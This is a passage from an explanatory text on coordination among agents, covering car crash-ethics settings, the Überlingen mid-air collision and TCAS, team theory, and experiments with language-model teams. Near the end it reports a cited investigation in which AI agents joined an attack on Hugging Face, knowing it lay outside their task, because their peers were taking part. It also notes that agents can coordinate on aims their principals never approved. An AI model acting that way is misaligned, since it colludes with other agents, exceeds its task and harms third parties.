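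Buchak took a middle position in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). A chooser who uses Buchak's risk-weighted measure gives extra weight to the worse-off without ignoring everyone else. The extra weight matters for income or health, which come in degrees, but makes no difference when the only question is who lives, for the reason given earlier.

People might also care how a rule spreads the risk, and none of this explains why. In Thoma's simple case, one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. A designer could choose the victim or toss a coin. The expected harm is the same, so a designer who only minimises expected harm has no reason to prefer the coin, though it seems fairer. For cars, this suggests that a rule that spreads the danger more evenly could sometimes be fairer, even with slightly more expected deaths.

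It also matters whether anyone knows in advance who will die. If cars change lane, 200 people a year will die on average, and nobody can name them beforehand. If the authorities could name them, those 200 people would face near-certain death, and telling them that the average risk is 2 in 100,000 would not answer their objection. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that a policy must be justifiable to each person in light of their prospects before the harm occurs. A policy that gives everybody a small risk in return for a larger benefit can pass this test even though someone will almost certainly die, but a policy that sacrifices the same number of known victims usually can't.

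The difference between known and unknown victims seems real to many people, but it complicates the argument that everyone would agree, because whether victims are known depends partly on how much data the authorities collect. A rule that everyone could accept might later become unacceptable only because someone had built a better database.

### Does each person have a definite risk?

All these comparisons assign each person a numerical risk, such as 3 in 100,000. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, doubts that such numbers usually describe an individual's situation. Her paper is about the risks people impose on others. In one example, people in a country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and cause 365 serious accidents, so an hour of dog walking carries an average risk of one in a million. But someone about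 to walk a pit bull called Faustus wants to know the risk from that dog, and may know of several things that make it more or less dangerous than most. There is usually no data on how those things combine.

Burri uses "probability" to mean the degree of belief that a conscientious and statistically expert person would have, given the available evidence. She argues that such a person would often refuse to give a figure for this dog and this walk. If so, a moral principle that depends on the figure can't guide the owner. The principle also implies that there is often no fact about whether the walk is permissible, which she finds implausible.

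The same difficulty affects the risks people bear. A 70-year-old who walks along an unlit lane to a night shift knows that the national average doesn't describe her. There may be statistics on older pedestrians and on unlit roads, but none on older pedestrians on unlit roads at night.

The argument for agreement can hold despite much of this, because people need to know only which rule is safer for them. Someone who never gets into a car knows that they are safer if cars change lane, even if they don't know by how much. A regulator needs only the expected total of deaths. Burri allows people to use broad statistics of this kind as long as they remember that the figures aren't tailored to anyone.

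Her objection is more serious for people who both walk and travel by car, since they have to compare two risks they can't measure. They might reasonably treat themselves as average and accept the rule with fewer deaths. But then they agree partly because they lack information, and an insurer with records of everyone's trips could tell some of them that the other rule would have been safer for them.

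### Choosing a setting for your own car

Even people who agree on a rule may not follow it if each can choose how their own car behaves. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that adjustable ethics settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, so everyone would be safer if the government imposed one setting on all cars.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan 2022), a set of slides on the argument, gives the main example. Three people are travelling in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats. Suppose a crash is about to kill everyone in one of the cars, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides which.

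If the pair's car decides, it saves the pair whether it is set to minimise deaths or to protect its passengers. The setting matters only when the lone traveller's car decides. That car sacrifices the traveller if it is set to minimise deaths, and kills the pair if it is set to protect its passenger. If all cars minimise deaths, one person dies every time. If all cars protect their passengers, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths.

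Johanna, one of the three, chooses a setting before she knows where she will sit. Her chance of dying also depends on the setting the others choose.

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna protects her passengers** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Suppose first that everyone minimises deaths. Johanna dies if she is travelling alone, which has a probability of one third, and is safe if she is in the pair. If she switches to the self-protective setting, she also survives when she is alone and her own car decides, which halves her risk of death to one sixth.

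If the others protect their passengers, she can also die as part of the pair when the lone traveller's car decides. This adds one third to her risk whatever her own setting. She still does better to protect herself, which lowers her risk from two thirds to one half.

Protecting herself is therefore the better choice for Johanna in both columns, and the same is true for everyone else. As a result, they all face a risk of one half when they could have had one third. The order of the four results and the gaps between them match the cap game. Switching to the self-protective setting lowers Johanna's own risk by one sixth and raises the others' combined risk by one third.

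People choosing a rule for everyone compare one third with one half, so they choose to minimise deaths. An owner choosing her own car's setting can't change anyone else's, so she compares the two numbers in one column and chooses to protect herself. She agreed to the rule sincerely, but her agreement doesn't protect her from the other cars or give her a safety reason to keep to it.

Bracanović writes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that Gogoll and Müller expect even unselfish owners to switch eventually, once they see that selfish ones are taking advantage of them. That seems likely if unselfish owners will sacrifice themselves only if others will too. But if all owners were like this, they would be in a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone could safely keep to the rule as long as each trusted the rest, and a public promise might be enough.

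The table also assumes that everyone is equally likely to travel alone. Suppose someone is the lone traveller in a share $q$ of these dilemmas. This person's risk is $q$ if all cars minimise deaths, and one half if all cars protect their passengers. Someone who nearly always drives alone is therefore safer if all cars protect their passengers, and making the death-minimising setting mandatory would protect families by increasing that person's risk. It might also encourage people to share cars.

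Owners don't face this temptation when they aren't in danger. In the lane-changing case, for example, a selfish owner has no safety reason to prefer one setting over the other. Such owners could easily keep to an agreement to minimise deaths, although even a small inconvenience, such as a slower journey, would give them a reason to break it.

### Objections to a mandatory setting

Critics often complain that a mandatory setting is paternalistic. Bracanović quotes a 2017 report in which an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister warned that the state would be prescribing a "correct" ethical choice in life-or-death situations. Bracanović adds that people would lose the chance to make a moral decision just when it mattered most.

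Thoma points out that a rule can be paternalistic only if the choice belonged to the individual, which is doubtful when that choice determines whether a stranger dies. She also notes that governments can stay neutral without letting each person decide, by looking for a common rule that everyone has reason to accept. When individual choice would leave everyone worse off, such a rule seems more respectful.

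Bracanović doubts that a vote could justify the rule, because a majority can be wrong about morality. A unanimous agreement would be harder to dismiss, since no outvoted minority would bear the burden. But unanimity is very hard to get when some people are more at risk than others, so his worry applies to most real countries.

His other main objection comes from Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Ordering a pizza uses the delivery driver as a means, but the driver agrees to it. People on the pavement have not agreed to die so that a car's passengers can live. Bracanović therefore rejects both selfish settings and the mandatory setting, which sacrifices some people to save a greater number.

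This objection is weaker against the lane change than it may seem. The car would save the pedestrian just as well if the other lane were empty, so the deaths of the people in it would be a side effect. By contrast, a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for organs uses that patient as a means.

The surgeon is a harder case for the argument that everyone would agree. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs, saving at least two patients each time. Suppose 300 people a year die for lack of an organ in a country of 10 million, and doctors could save them all by killing 100 others. If everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a donor, the lottery lowers each person's yearly risk from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. The reasoning used for cars implies that everyone should agree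 to the lottery, yet most people find it appalling.

Utilitarians can reject the lottery because of its side effects, since people would be afraid and might avoid hospitals altogether. Bracanović expects a mandatory setting to have similar side effects. That is possible, but it is an empirical prediction, and people already live with cars that might kill them. If a crash rule did cause widespread fear, a regulator could count that fear among the rule's harms.

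Other critics think that minimising harm leaves out people's rights. In 1967 Philippa Foot argued that the duty not to injure someone is usually stronger than the duty to help someone else. On this view, a car shouldn't mount the pavement and kill one person in a café to save two on the road. People who choose only by their own chance of survival have no reason to make this exception, since they are as likely as anyone to be among the two on the road. If the exception is right, the argument for agreement is incomplete.

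The lane-changing case is harder to classify. The two people in the other car were safe until the self-driving car moved towards them, and that is a reason to stay in lane even for someone who isn't averse to risk. But they chose to join the traffic and accept its dangers, unlike someone sitting in a café. Critics who want to protect bystanders would have to decide which of these facts matters. A rule could then minimise deaths among people who count as road users and forbid cars to endanger anyone else.

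Bracanović proposes giving cars no ethics settings, so that no program chooses one life over another. But a car also affects people's safety when nobody is about to crash. If it gives a cyclist more room, for example, it may move closer to oncoming traffic, and a manufacturer that leaves out the ethics setting still decides how much room to give. Krügel argues that automated cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic whether or not anyone intends it, and that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" doesn't avoid the question of how to distribute it.

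### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that people want others to follow a rule they would rather not follow themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of Americans between June and November 2015 and analysed 1,928 responses. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

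In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In another survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

Respondents were less keen to buy a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people than they were for others to have one. In a survey, 267 people each divided 100 points among several types of car. This type received a median of 50 points for how moral it was, 50 for how comfortable respondents were with other people having it, and 33 for how likely they were to buy it.

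Two other surveys asked about buying more directly, on a scale that ran up to 100.

| Situation | People surveyed | Median likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protective car, with a family member aboard | 259 | 50 |
| Casualty-minimising car, with a family member aboard | 259 | 19 |
| No government rule on sacrificing passengers | 393 | 59 |
| Government rule that cars must minimise deaths | 393 | 21 |

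The first two rows fit a prisoner's dilemma, since respondents would rather own the car that protects them. The last two fit less well, because people caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds everyone, but these respondents said the rule would put them off. In the same survey, they tended to think the government shouldn't impose it. Even when they imagined travelling alone and dying to save ten pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for their average support for imposing it was 36 to 48 out of 100.

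The wording may explain part of this, because respondents pictured themselves as the passenger and never as one of the ten pedestrians. For someone certain to be the passenger, the rule only adds danger, but someone equally likely to be any of the eleven people would have a 1 in 11 chance of dying with the rule and a 10 in 11 chance without it.

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested the effect of that change of viewpoint in seven experiments with 6,261 participants, reported in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019). Some participants first considered what they would want if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be, then answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They were more willing than other participants to favour the greater number, including when they judged a policy for self-driving cars. So people's answers move towards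 the rule when they think as if they were equally at risk. The experiments don't show that people who know their real position would keep to the rule once it worked against them.

Buyers can also keep driving themselves, a third option that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandatory rule could cost lives overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. Suppose that for every million cars, human drivers kill 100 people a year, self-protective automated cars kill 10 and casualty-minimising ones kill 9. The rule would save one life a year for every million buyers. But if it led more than about one buyer in 90 to keep driving themselves, total deaths would rise.

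This calculation shows that a little resistance would be enough to cancel the benefit, but the surveys are poor evidence of how much resistance there would be. Respondents were paid 25 cents to imagine certain death in a vivid emergency, years before driverless taxis were available to the public. A real buyer would weigh a very small difference in risk against the car's price, comfort and other features. If the self-protective setting lowered an owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10 million, an owner who valued their own life at $10 million in such trade-offs would pay only $1 a year for it. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may not represent the American population and that attitudes to such a new issue could change.

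The surveys are better evidence for the contrast between what people approve of and what they want for themselves, because the same respondents gave both answers. Even that contrast may be smaller when the outcomes are uncertain. Krügel reports a representative survey in Germany in which participants used an interactive picture of a traffic situation to choose how an automated car should drive. They were willing to accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users, and they didn't simply try to avoid collisions. Accepting a little extra risk is easier than accepting certain death, and it is much closer to what passengers in a real car would have to accept.

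Passengers in driverless taxis don't choose a setting, because the company that runs the fleet chooses it. That removes the temptation from individual owners but may pass it on to the companies. If passengers prefer cars set to protect them first, a company could win customers by offering such cars, and its rivals would then have a reason to do the same.

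## Is a shared objective enough for agents to coordinate?

Even if every company gave its cars the same aim, the cars could get in one another's way, because a shared aim doesn't determine which car does what. Two aircraft flying towards each other at the same height face the simplest form of this problem. Both crews want only to avoid a collision, and they will miss each other if one climbs and the other descends. If a miss is worth 1 to both crews and a collision 0, the payoffs are as follows.

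| | Other aircraft climbs | Other aircraft descends |
|---|---|---|
| **One aircraft climbs** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **One aircraft descends** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a common-payoff game, like that of the two drivers who only want to keep to the same side of the road. It has two best outcomes, and neither crew prefers one to the other. Each crew knows that it should do the opposite of what the other does, but it can't act on this until it knows what the other will do. If both choose at random, they collide half the time. A simple rule that both follow, such as "always climb", makes them collide every time, so they need a rule that gives them different instructions.

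### How TCAS breaks the tie

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which supplies such a rule. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes how it works. Each aircraft's TCAS unit tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radios that report an aircraft's identity and altitude, and predicts how closely they will pass. At cruising height, the unit alerts the crew to a threat about 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it orders a climb or descent, which the pilots fly by hand.

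The two units coordinate their orders by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The software avoids making the flight paths cross, which normally means that the higher aircraft climbs. Ties are broken using each aircraft's identification number, called its Mode S address. According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), the aircraft with the lower address is the "master" and controls the choice of direction. This works because no two aircraft have the same address and both units can compare them, even though the address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb.

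### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at right angles to each other at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so the automated collision-avoidance system, TCAS, ordered it to descend and the Tupolev to climb. But an air traffic controller in Zurich had noticed the conflict late and had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

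| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both crews start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
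| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the captain had replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either the controller or TCAS could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had relied on the same one. The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so a crew relying on him would have stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev would then have passed about 1,100 feet below, since the collision happened at 34,890 feet. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. TCAS had determined which aircraft should climb, but the crews still had to agree on whether to follow it.

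The rules didn't make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also called air traffic control instructions one of the most important tools for avoiding collisions. International guidance left pilots free to use their best judgement. BFU listed these contradictions among the causes, along with the Zurich centre's practice of leaving one controller alone at night, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS order. It concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it.

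TCAS could in principle have reversed its orders once the Tupolev went the wrong way, but the version on both aircraft did this only if they were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The aircraft descended at similar rates and never met that condition, so TCAS kept ordering the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

AeroSafety World (2009) reported that version 7.1 of the software would correct this fault. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes tests of the new reversal logic on more than eight million simulated encounters, including some in which one pilot ignored TCAS. The tests also checked whether the change would cause problems when both pilots complied. The tie-break had complicated the repair. EUROCONTROL found that an earlier proposal could help in only half of one group of cases, because the master aircraft controls the direction.

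The new version is now mandatory in European airspace, according to the reference article *TCAS II version 7.1*, and international rules require pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it.

### What a common aim removes and what it leaves

A common payoff gives an agent no reason to lie to its partners or break promises to them, because any harm to them lowers its own payoff too. If one crew radios that it is climbing, the other can believe it. By contrast, when two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, a driver who says "I'm going first" could be bluffing.

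A common payoff also rules out externalities, since every effect on a partner is already part of the agent's own payoff. The best joint outcome is an equilibrium because no agent can improve on a payoff already at its maximum, so agents with a common payoff can't be in a prisoner's dilemma. They can still face several equally good outcomes, as the two aircraft do, or get stuck at an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another.

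Agents with a shared objective may also know different things. Everyone at Überlingen wanted the aircraft to miss each other, but nobody had all the relevant information. The controller didn't know about the TCAS orders, because the automatic link that would have sent them to the ground was not yet in use. He told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already begun to descend, and that it was on their right when it was on their left. The Boeing's captain could hear the controller tell the Tupolev to descend, but his own TCAS order came during the last second of that message. The BFU thinks he probably never connected the two.

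### Teams with private information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this kind of problem in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members share one payoff but have different information and make different decisions. Team theory covers how each member should act on its information and what further information would be worth to the team.

Suppose two depots, North and South, can each send a lorry to a village. One delivery is worth 10, a second adds nothing, and each trip costs 6. Each depot's road is open on half of all days, independently of the other's, and each depot knows only whether its own road is open.

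| Plan | Expected value of deliveries | Expected cost of trips | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both depots send a lorry whenever they can | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Only North sends a lorry when it can | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Only South sends a lorry when it can | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| North sends one if it can, and otherwise asks South to | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Without communication, the best plan is to make one depot responsible and have the other do nothing. Either depot can be the responsible one, but they have to agree on which. If both take responsibility, the net value falls to 1.5, and if neither does, it falls to 0.

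One yes-or-no message from North raises the net value from 2 to 3, so the radio is worth up to 1 a day to the team. Telling both depots everything would add no more, because even a single manager who could see both roads could achieve only 3. Agents can therefore communicate very little and still coordinate well, as long as they share the fact that changes someone's decision.

In some teams, the members can find the best plan by improving their own parts one at a time. Radner proved in 1962 that this is possible when the payoff changes smoothly with everyone's decisions and is shaped like a single rounded hill, because then a plan that no member can improve alone is the best plan overall. A team deciding how much each factory should produce might meet this condition, but two crews choosing between climbing and descending don't, because they have no options in between.

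### How hard it is to find the best plan

The depots can compare their few plans by hand, but a team that acts over many steps has far more to choose from. An agent's policy specifies an action for every observation history it might have. Suppose an agent acts ten times, chooses between two actions each time and receives one of two possible observations between actions. There are 1,023 possible histories, so the agent has $2^{1023}$ policies, a number with 308 digits. With two such agents, the number of joint policies has 616 digits.

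*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) showed that in general there is no fast alternative to checking every joint plan, even for two agents with a common payoff. It classified the problem as NEXP-complete, like the hardest problems in Allen and Zilberstein's comparison, assuming there are fewer steps than possible states of the world.

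NEXP ("nondeterministic exponential time") covers problems for which a computer could check a correct answer in exponential time, which can double each time the problem's description grows slightly. A problem is "NEXP-complete" if it is among the hardest of these. Checking a team's plan can take this long because the plan itself may be enormous. Finding one probably takes more than exponential time in the worst case, as most experts believe, though nobody has proved this.

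The difficulty comes largely from having separate agents. A single controller that sees the full state can find its best plan in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. If the controller sees only part of the state, finding the best plan is much harder but still takes only a moderate amount of memory. With two agents, each must also allow for everything the other might have seen.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, in which only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent learns the position of one square and must name a tile for it without knowing its partner's square. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares touch, they must name tiles that may lie next to each other. Since any two squares might come up, the agents can be sure of success only if they have agreed on a valid design for the entire floor. A single controller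 who knew both squares could pick two tiles that fit without having a design for the rest of the floor.

A floor with $2^{30}$ squares along each side has more than a billion billion squares, but its width takes only 31 binary digits to write down. A problem with a very short description can therefore require an extremely large plan.

These are worst cases, and many real teams have easier problems. The Mars rovers discussed earlier couldn't change each other's situations, which made their planning much simpler. Free, instant communication also helps a great deal, because agents that always share everything they see can plan as one controller. Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't always help, since Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that guaranteeing a close approximation can be just as hard as finding the best plan.

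### Learning from a shared reward

Agents that can't calculate a good plan may learn one by trial and error. In a team, however, every agent receives the same reward, so an agent can't easily tell whether its own action helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose 100 agents are still choosing at random between an option that adds 1 to the team's total and one that adds nothing. The other 99 agents' combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 5, so an agent would need roughly 400 rounds to detect the effect of its own choice on the total with reasonable confidence. If it could see its own contribution, two rounds would be enough. Designers can sometimes fix this by rewarding each agent for the difference between the team's actual score and an estimate of what the team would have scored without that agent's action.

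Even two agents that can measure rewards accurately can learn to choose the wrong actions. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier gave an example in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Two learners repeatedly choose among three actions, called X, Y and Z here, and both receive the number in the cell for their pair of actions.

| | Column learner: X | Column learner: Y | Column learner: Z |
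|---|---|---|---|
| **Row learner: X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row learner: Y** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row learner: Z** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The learners do best when both choose X, which gives them 11. But if they start by trying actions at random, the row learner averages −6.3 from X, −5.7 from Y and 1.7 from Z, and the column learner averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore come to favour Z, which gives them 5.

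While the column learner sticks to Z, the row learner finds that Y yields 6 and switches to it. The column learner then finds that Y yields 7 and switches too. Neither can now do better by switching alone. If either tries X while the other plays Y, both get −30, which looks like strong evidence against X. The learners end up 4 points below the best outcome, even though each switch improved their result.

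A learner would choose X over Y only if it thought there was more than a 47% chance that its partner would also choose X. Neither learner would expect this from experience, since both have been avoiding X.

Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that could see each other's actions. Such a learner can work out that X is bad only in combination with Y, but X is still a poor choice while its partner keeps choosing Y. Like the hunters who both settle for hares, the learners can still be stuck because each has to take a risk at the same time as the other.

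### Working with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can develop a convention, even if it isn't the best one. A partner that trained elsewhere may have a different convention.

Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues illustrated the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself learns to pull one of the nine better levers, but chance determines which one. Two agents that trained separately will match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would average 0.9 points if both pulled the tenth lever, which they can each identify because it is the only one with a different value.

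Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method, leads agents to choose the tenth lever. It randomly relabels equivalent options during training, so an agent can't rely on an arbitrary choice such as "the third lever". Choosing any of the nine better levers then earns 0.11 on average, while choosing the tenth earns 0.9.

The researchers also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents from one leading training method averaged about 24 with the partners they had trained with, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same method. Many had learned private codes, such as using a hint about one colour to mean something unrelated. Adding Other-Play raised the average score with new partners to about 15, and combining it with another training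 technique raised it to about 22.

Other-Play works only if the designer knows which options are equivalent and the partner reasons in a similar way. It can also leave ties. If eight levers were worth 1 and two were worth 0.9, Other-Play would favour the 0.9 levers, but two strangers would still choose the same one only half the time.

Later work has relied less on knowing such symmetries in advance. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained agents with a single partner across a very wide variety of cooking-game layouts. These agents worked better with new partners, including people, than agents trained with many partners on one layout. This suggests they had learned general cooperative skills, such as keeping out of a partner's way, though only within one kind of game.

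Language models have another advantage, since they have read how people play and can understand messages from strangers. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 of them at Hanabi in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026). With help in tracking what each player could deduce, the strongest averaged more than 15 points, while experienced humans and specialised programs score above 20. When different models played together, their scores were roughly what their individual strengths would suggest, and did not collapse as they had for the earlier agents with private codes.

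Outside games, coordination with strangers depends on who can set the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deployments where one organisation governs every agent, deployments where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs all the agents can impose a convention. A hospital, for example, might give each assistant its own list of patients. On the open internet, an agent may meet a partner whose conventions nobody has checked. The partner may also have different aims, but even two agents with the same aim would need a common way to divide the work.

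### Teams of language models

Several recent experiments compared teams of language-model agents with a single agent on the same task. The results depended heavily on whether the task could be divided cleanly.

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of coding agents in *CooperBench*, a set of more than 600 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working on its own copy of the code. The agents could message each other, and they succeeded only if both features worked after their code was combined. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

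Talking to each other reduced direct clashes between the agents' edits but didn't improve their overall success. Their messages were often vague, late or wrong. Some agents broke their commitments, and others ignored what their partners had told them and formed false expectations about their partners' work. The agents failed to keep their plans consistent, but this wasn't defection of the kind found in a prisoner's dilemma, because nothing in the task rewarded a broken promise. Both models now have several successors, which may do better.

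Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) studied private information more directly in *HiddenBench*. They adapted a psychology test in which each group member has some facts that everyone shares and some that no one else has. The group has to combine the private facts to find the right answer, because the shared facts point to a wrong one. Groups of language-model agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. This suggests that the groups failed mainly because they didn't bring out and use what their members knew.

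Teams can beat single agents on tasks whose parts can be done separately. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different questions at the same time, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. When agents split up such a task, they have to keep telling one another what has changed, which leaves them less capacity for the task itself.

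In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu and colleagues found that teams of agents often scored below their best member, even when the other members knew who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions instead of deferring to the expert. As with the captain and copilot at Überlingen, the right information was available, but the team didn't act on it.

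*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of many such teams and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some were failures between agents, such as withholding useful information or ignoring a partner's suggestion. Others came from unclear instructions about each agent's role, or from teams stopping without properly checking their work. A better model might avoid some of these failures, but unclear roles are a fault in the team's design.

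### Do copies coordinate more easily?

Copies of one model have an advantage when they need to make the same choice. If a model picks "climb" 90% of the time, two copies choosing separately will match 82% of the time. But if one aircraft needs to climb and the other to descend, the copies will choose differently only 18% of the time. A second model that picks "descend" 90% of the time would be a better partner, because the two models would differ 82% of the time.

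Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identical computers in a symmetrical network can't reliably choose a leader if they all follow the same fixed program, because whatever one does, the others do too. They need to make random choices or have something that distinguishes them, such as the identification numbers that TCAS uses.

Experiments with language models fit this pattern. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents from a population of copies of a language model and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list, whichever name it was. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but the whole population soon settled on one name.

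*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a game in which copies of a language model had to complement one another. Each agent picked a number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk, and after each round they learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If every agent reacts to "too low" by raising its number, the group can overshoot. Giving the agents different personas made their behaviour more distinct. When they were also told to think about what the others might do, they complemented one another better.

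Few experiments compare copies with mixed teams on the same task. The Hanabi results suggest that a model's skill can matter more than whether its partner is a copy, but players in that game can exchange hints. When agents can't communicate, it probably matters more whether they share habits and whether the task rewards them for matching or differing.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes Anthropic's observation that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents naturally produces coordination. Agents can also coordinate on an aim their principals never approved. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In their messages, the agents described the attack as outside their task, but they continued, and one gave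 as a reason that its peers were taking part.

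## When does one agent's choice raise the risk of others?

Agents with a common payoff gain from protecting one another, but agents with separate principals may not, because a precaution that makes everyone safer can leave the agent that takes it worse off overall. Whether an agent takes the precaution depends on how burdensome it is and often on how many other agents have already taken it.

### Two agents and one precaution

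Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analysed this problem using the example of airlines that must each decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. A bomb in an unscreened bag may explode on a plane of the airline that accepted it or, after a transfer, on another airline's plane. When the paper was published, El Al was the only airline that screened bags arriving from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

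Suppose two agents each stand to lose $L$. An unprotected agent brings this loss on itself with probability $p$ and passes it to the other agent with probability $q$. An agent can pay $c$ to prevent both, but it can't block a loss from the other agent. Both agents are risk neutral, and a second loss does no further harm, as when a plane has already been destroyed. Each agent's expected cost is then as follows.

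| | Other agent protects | Other agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent protects** | $c$ | $c + qL$ |
| **Agent doesn't** | $pL$ | $pL + (1-p)qL$ |

If the other agent protects, protecting is cheaper when $c < pL$. If the other agent doesn't, protecting is cheaper when

$$c + qL < pL + (1-p)qL,$$

which simplifies to $c < p(1-q)L$. This threshold is lower because an agent that has paid for protection may still suffer the loss through the other agent's carelessness.

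Let $L$ be 1,000, $p$ be 0.1 and $q$ be 0.2. An agent should then pay up to 100 for protection if the other agent has it, and up to 80 if the other doesn't.

| Cost of protection | Each agent's cost if both protect | Cost to an agent that protects alone | Cost to an agent that leaves protecting to the other | Each agent's cost if neither protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 270 | 100 | 280 |
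| 90 | 90 | 290 | 100 | 280 |
| 110 | 110 | 310 | 100 | 280 |

At a cost of 70, protecting is better whatever the other agent does. The agents' interests align, even though each affects the other's risk.

When protection costs 90, an agent should protect only if the other does. There are two equilibria, one in which both protect and each bears a cost of 90, and one in which neither protects and each bears 280. This is a coordination problem like the stag hunt.

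When protection costs 110, neither agent protects, though both would gain if both did. If one agent protects, the other can save 10 by not protecting, but this raises the first agent's expected loss by 200. The agents face a prisoner's dilemma whenever protection costs between 100 and 280.

If $q$ is zero, the agents have payoff independence again. Both thresholds are then 100, so an agent that refuses to pay 110 makes the right choice for itself and for the pair.

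### Larger groups

Adding more airlines hardly changes these thresholds, because a bomb can destroy only one plane. If an unscreened bomb is equally likely to reach any of the other airlines, the lower threshold rises from 80 with two airlines to about 82 with very many.

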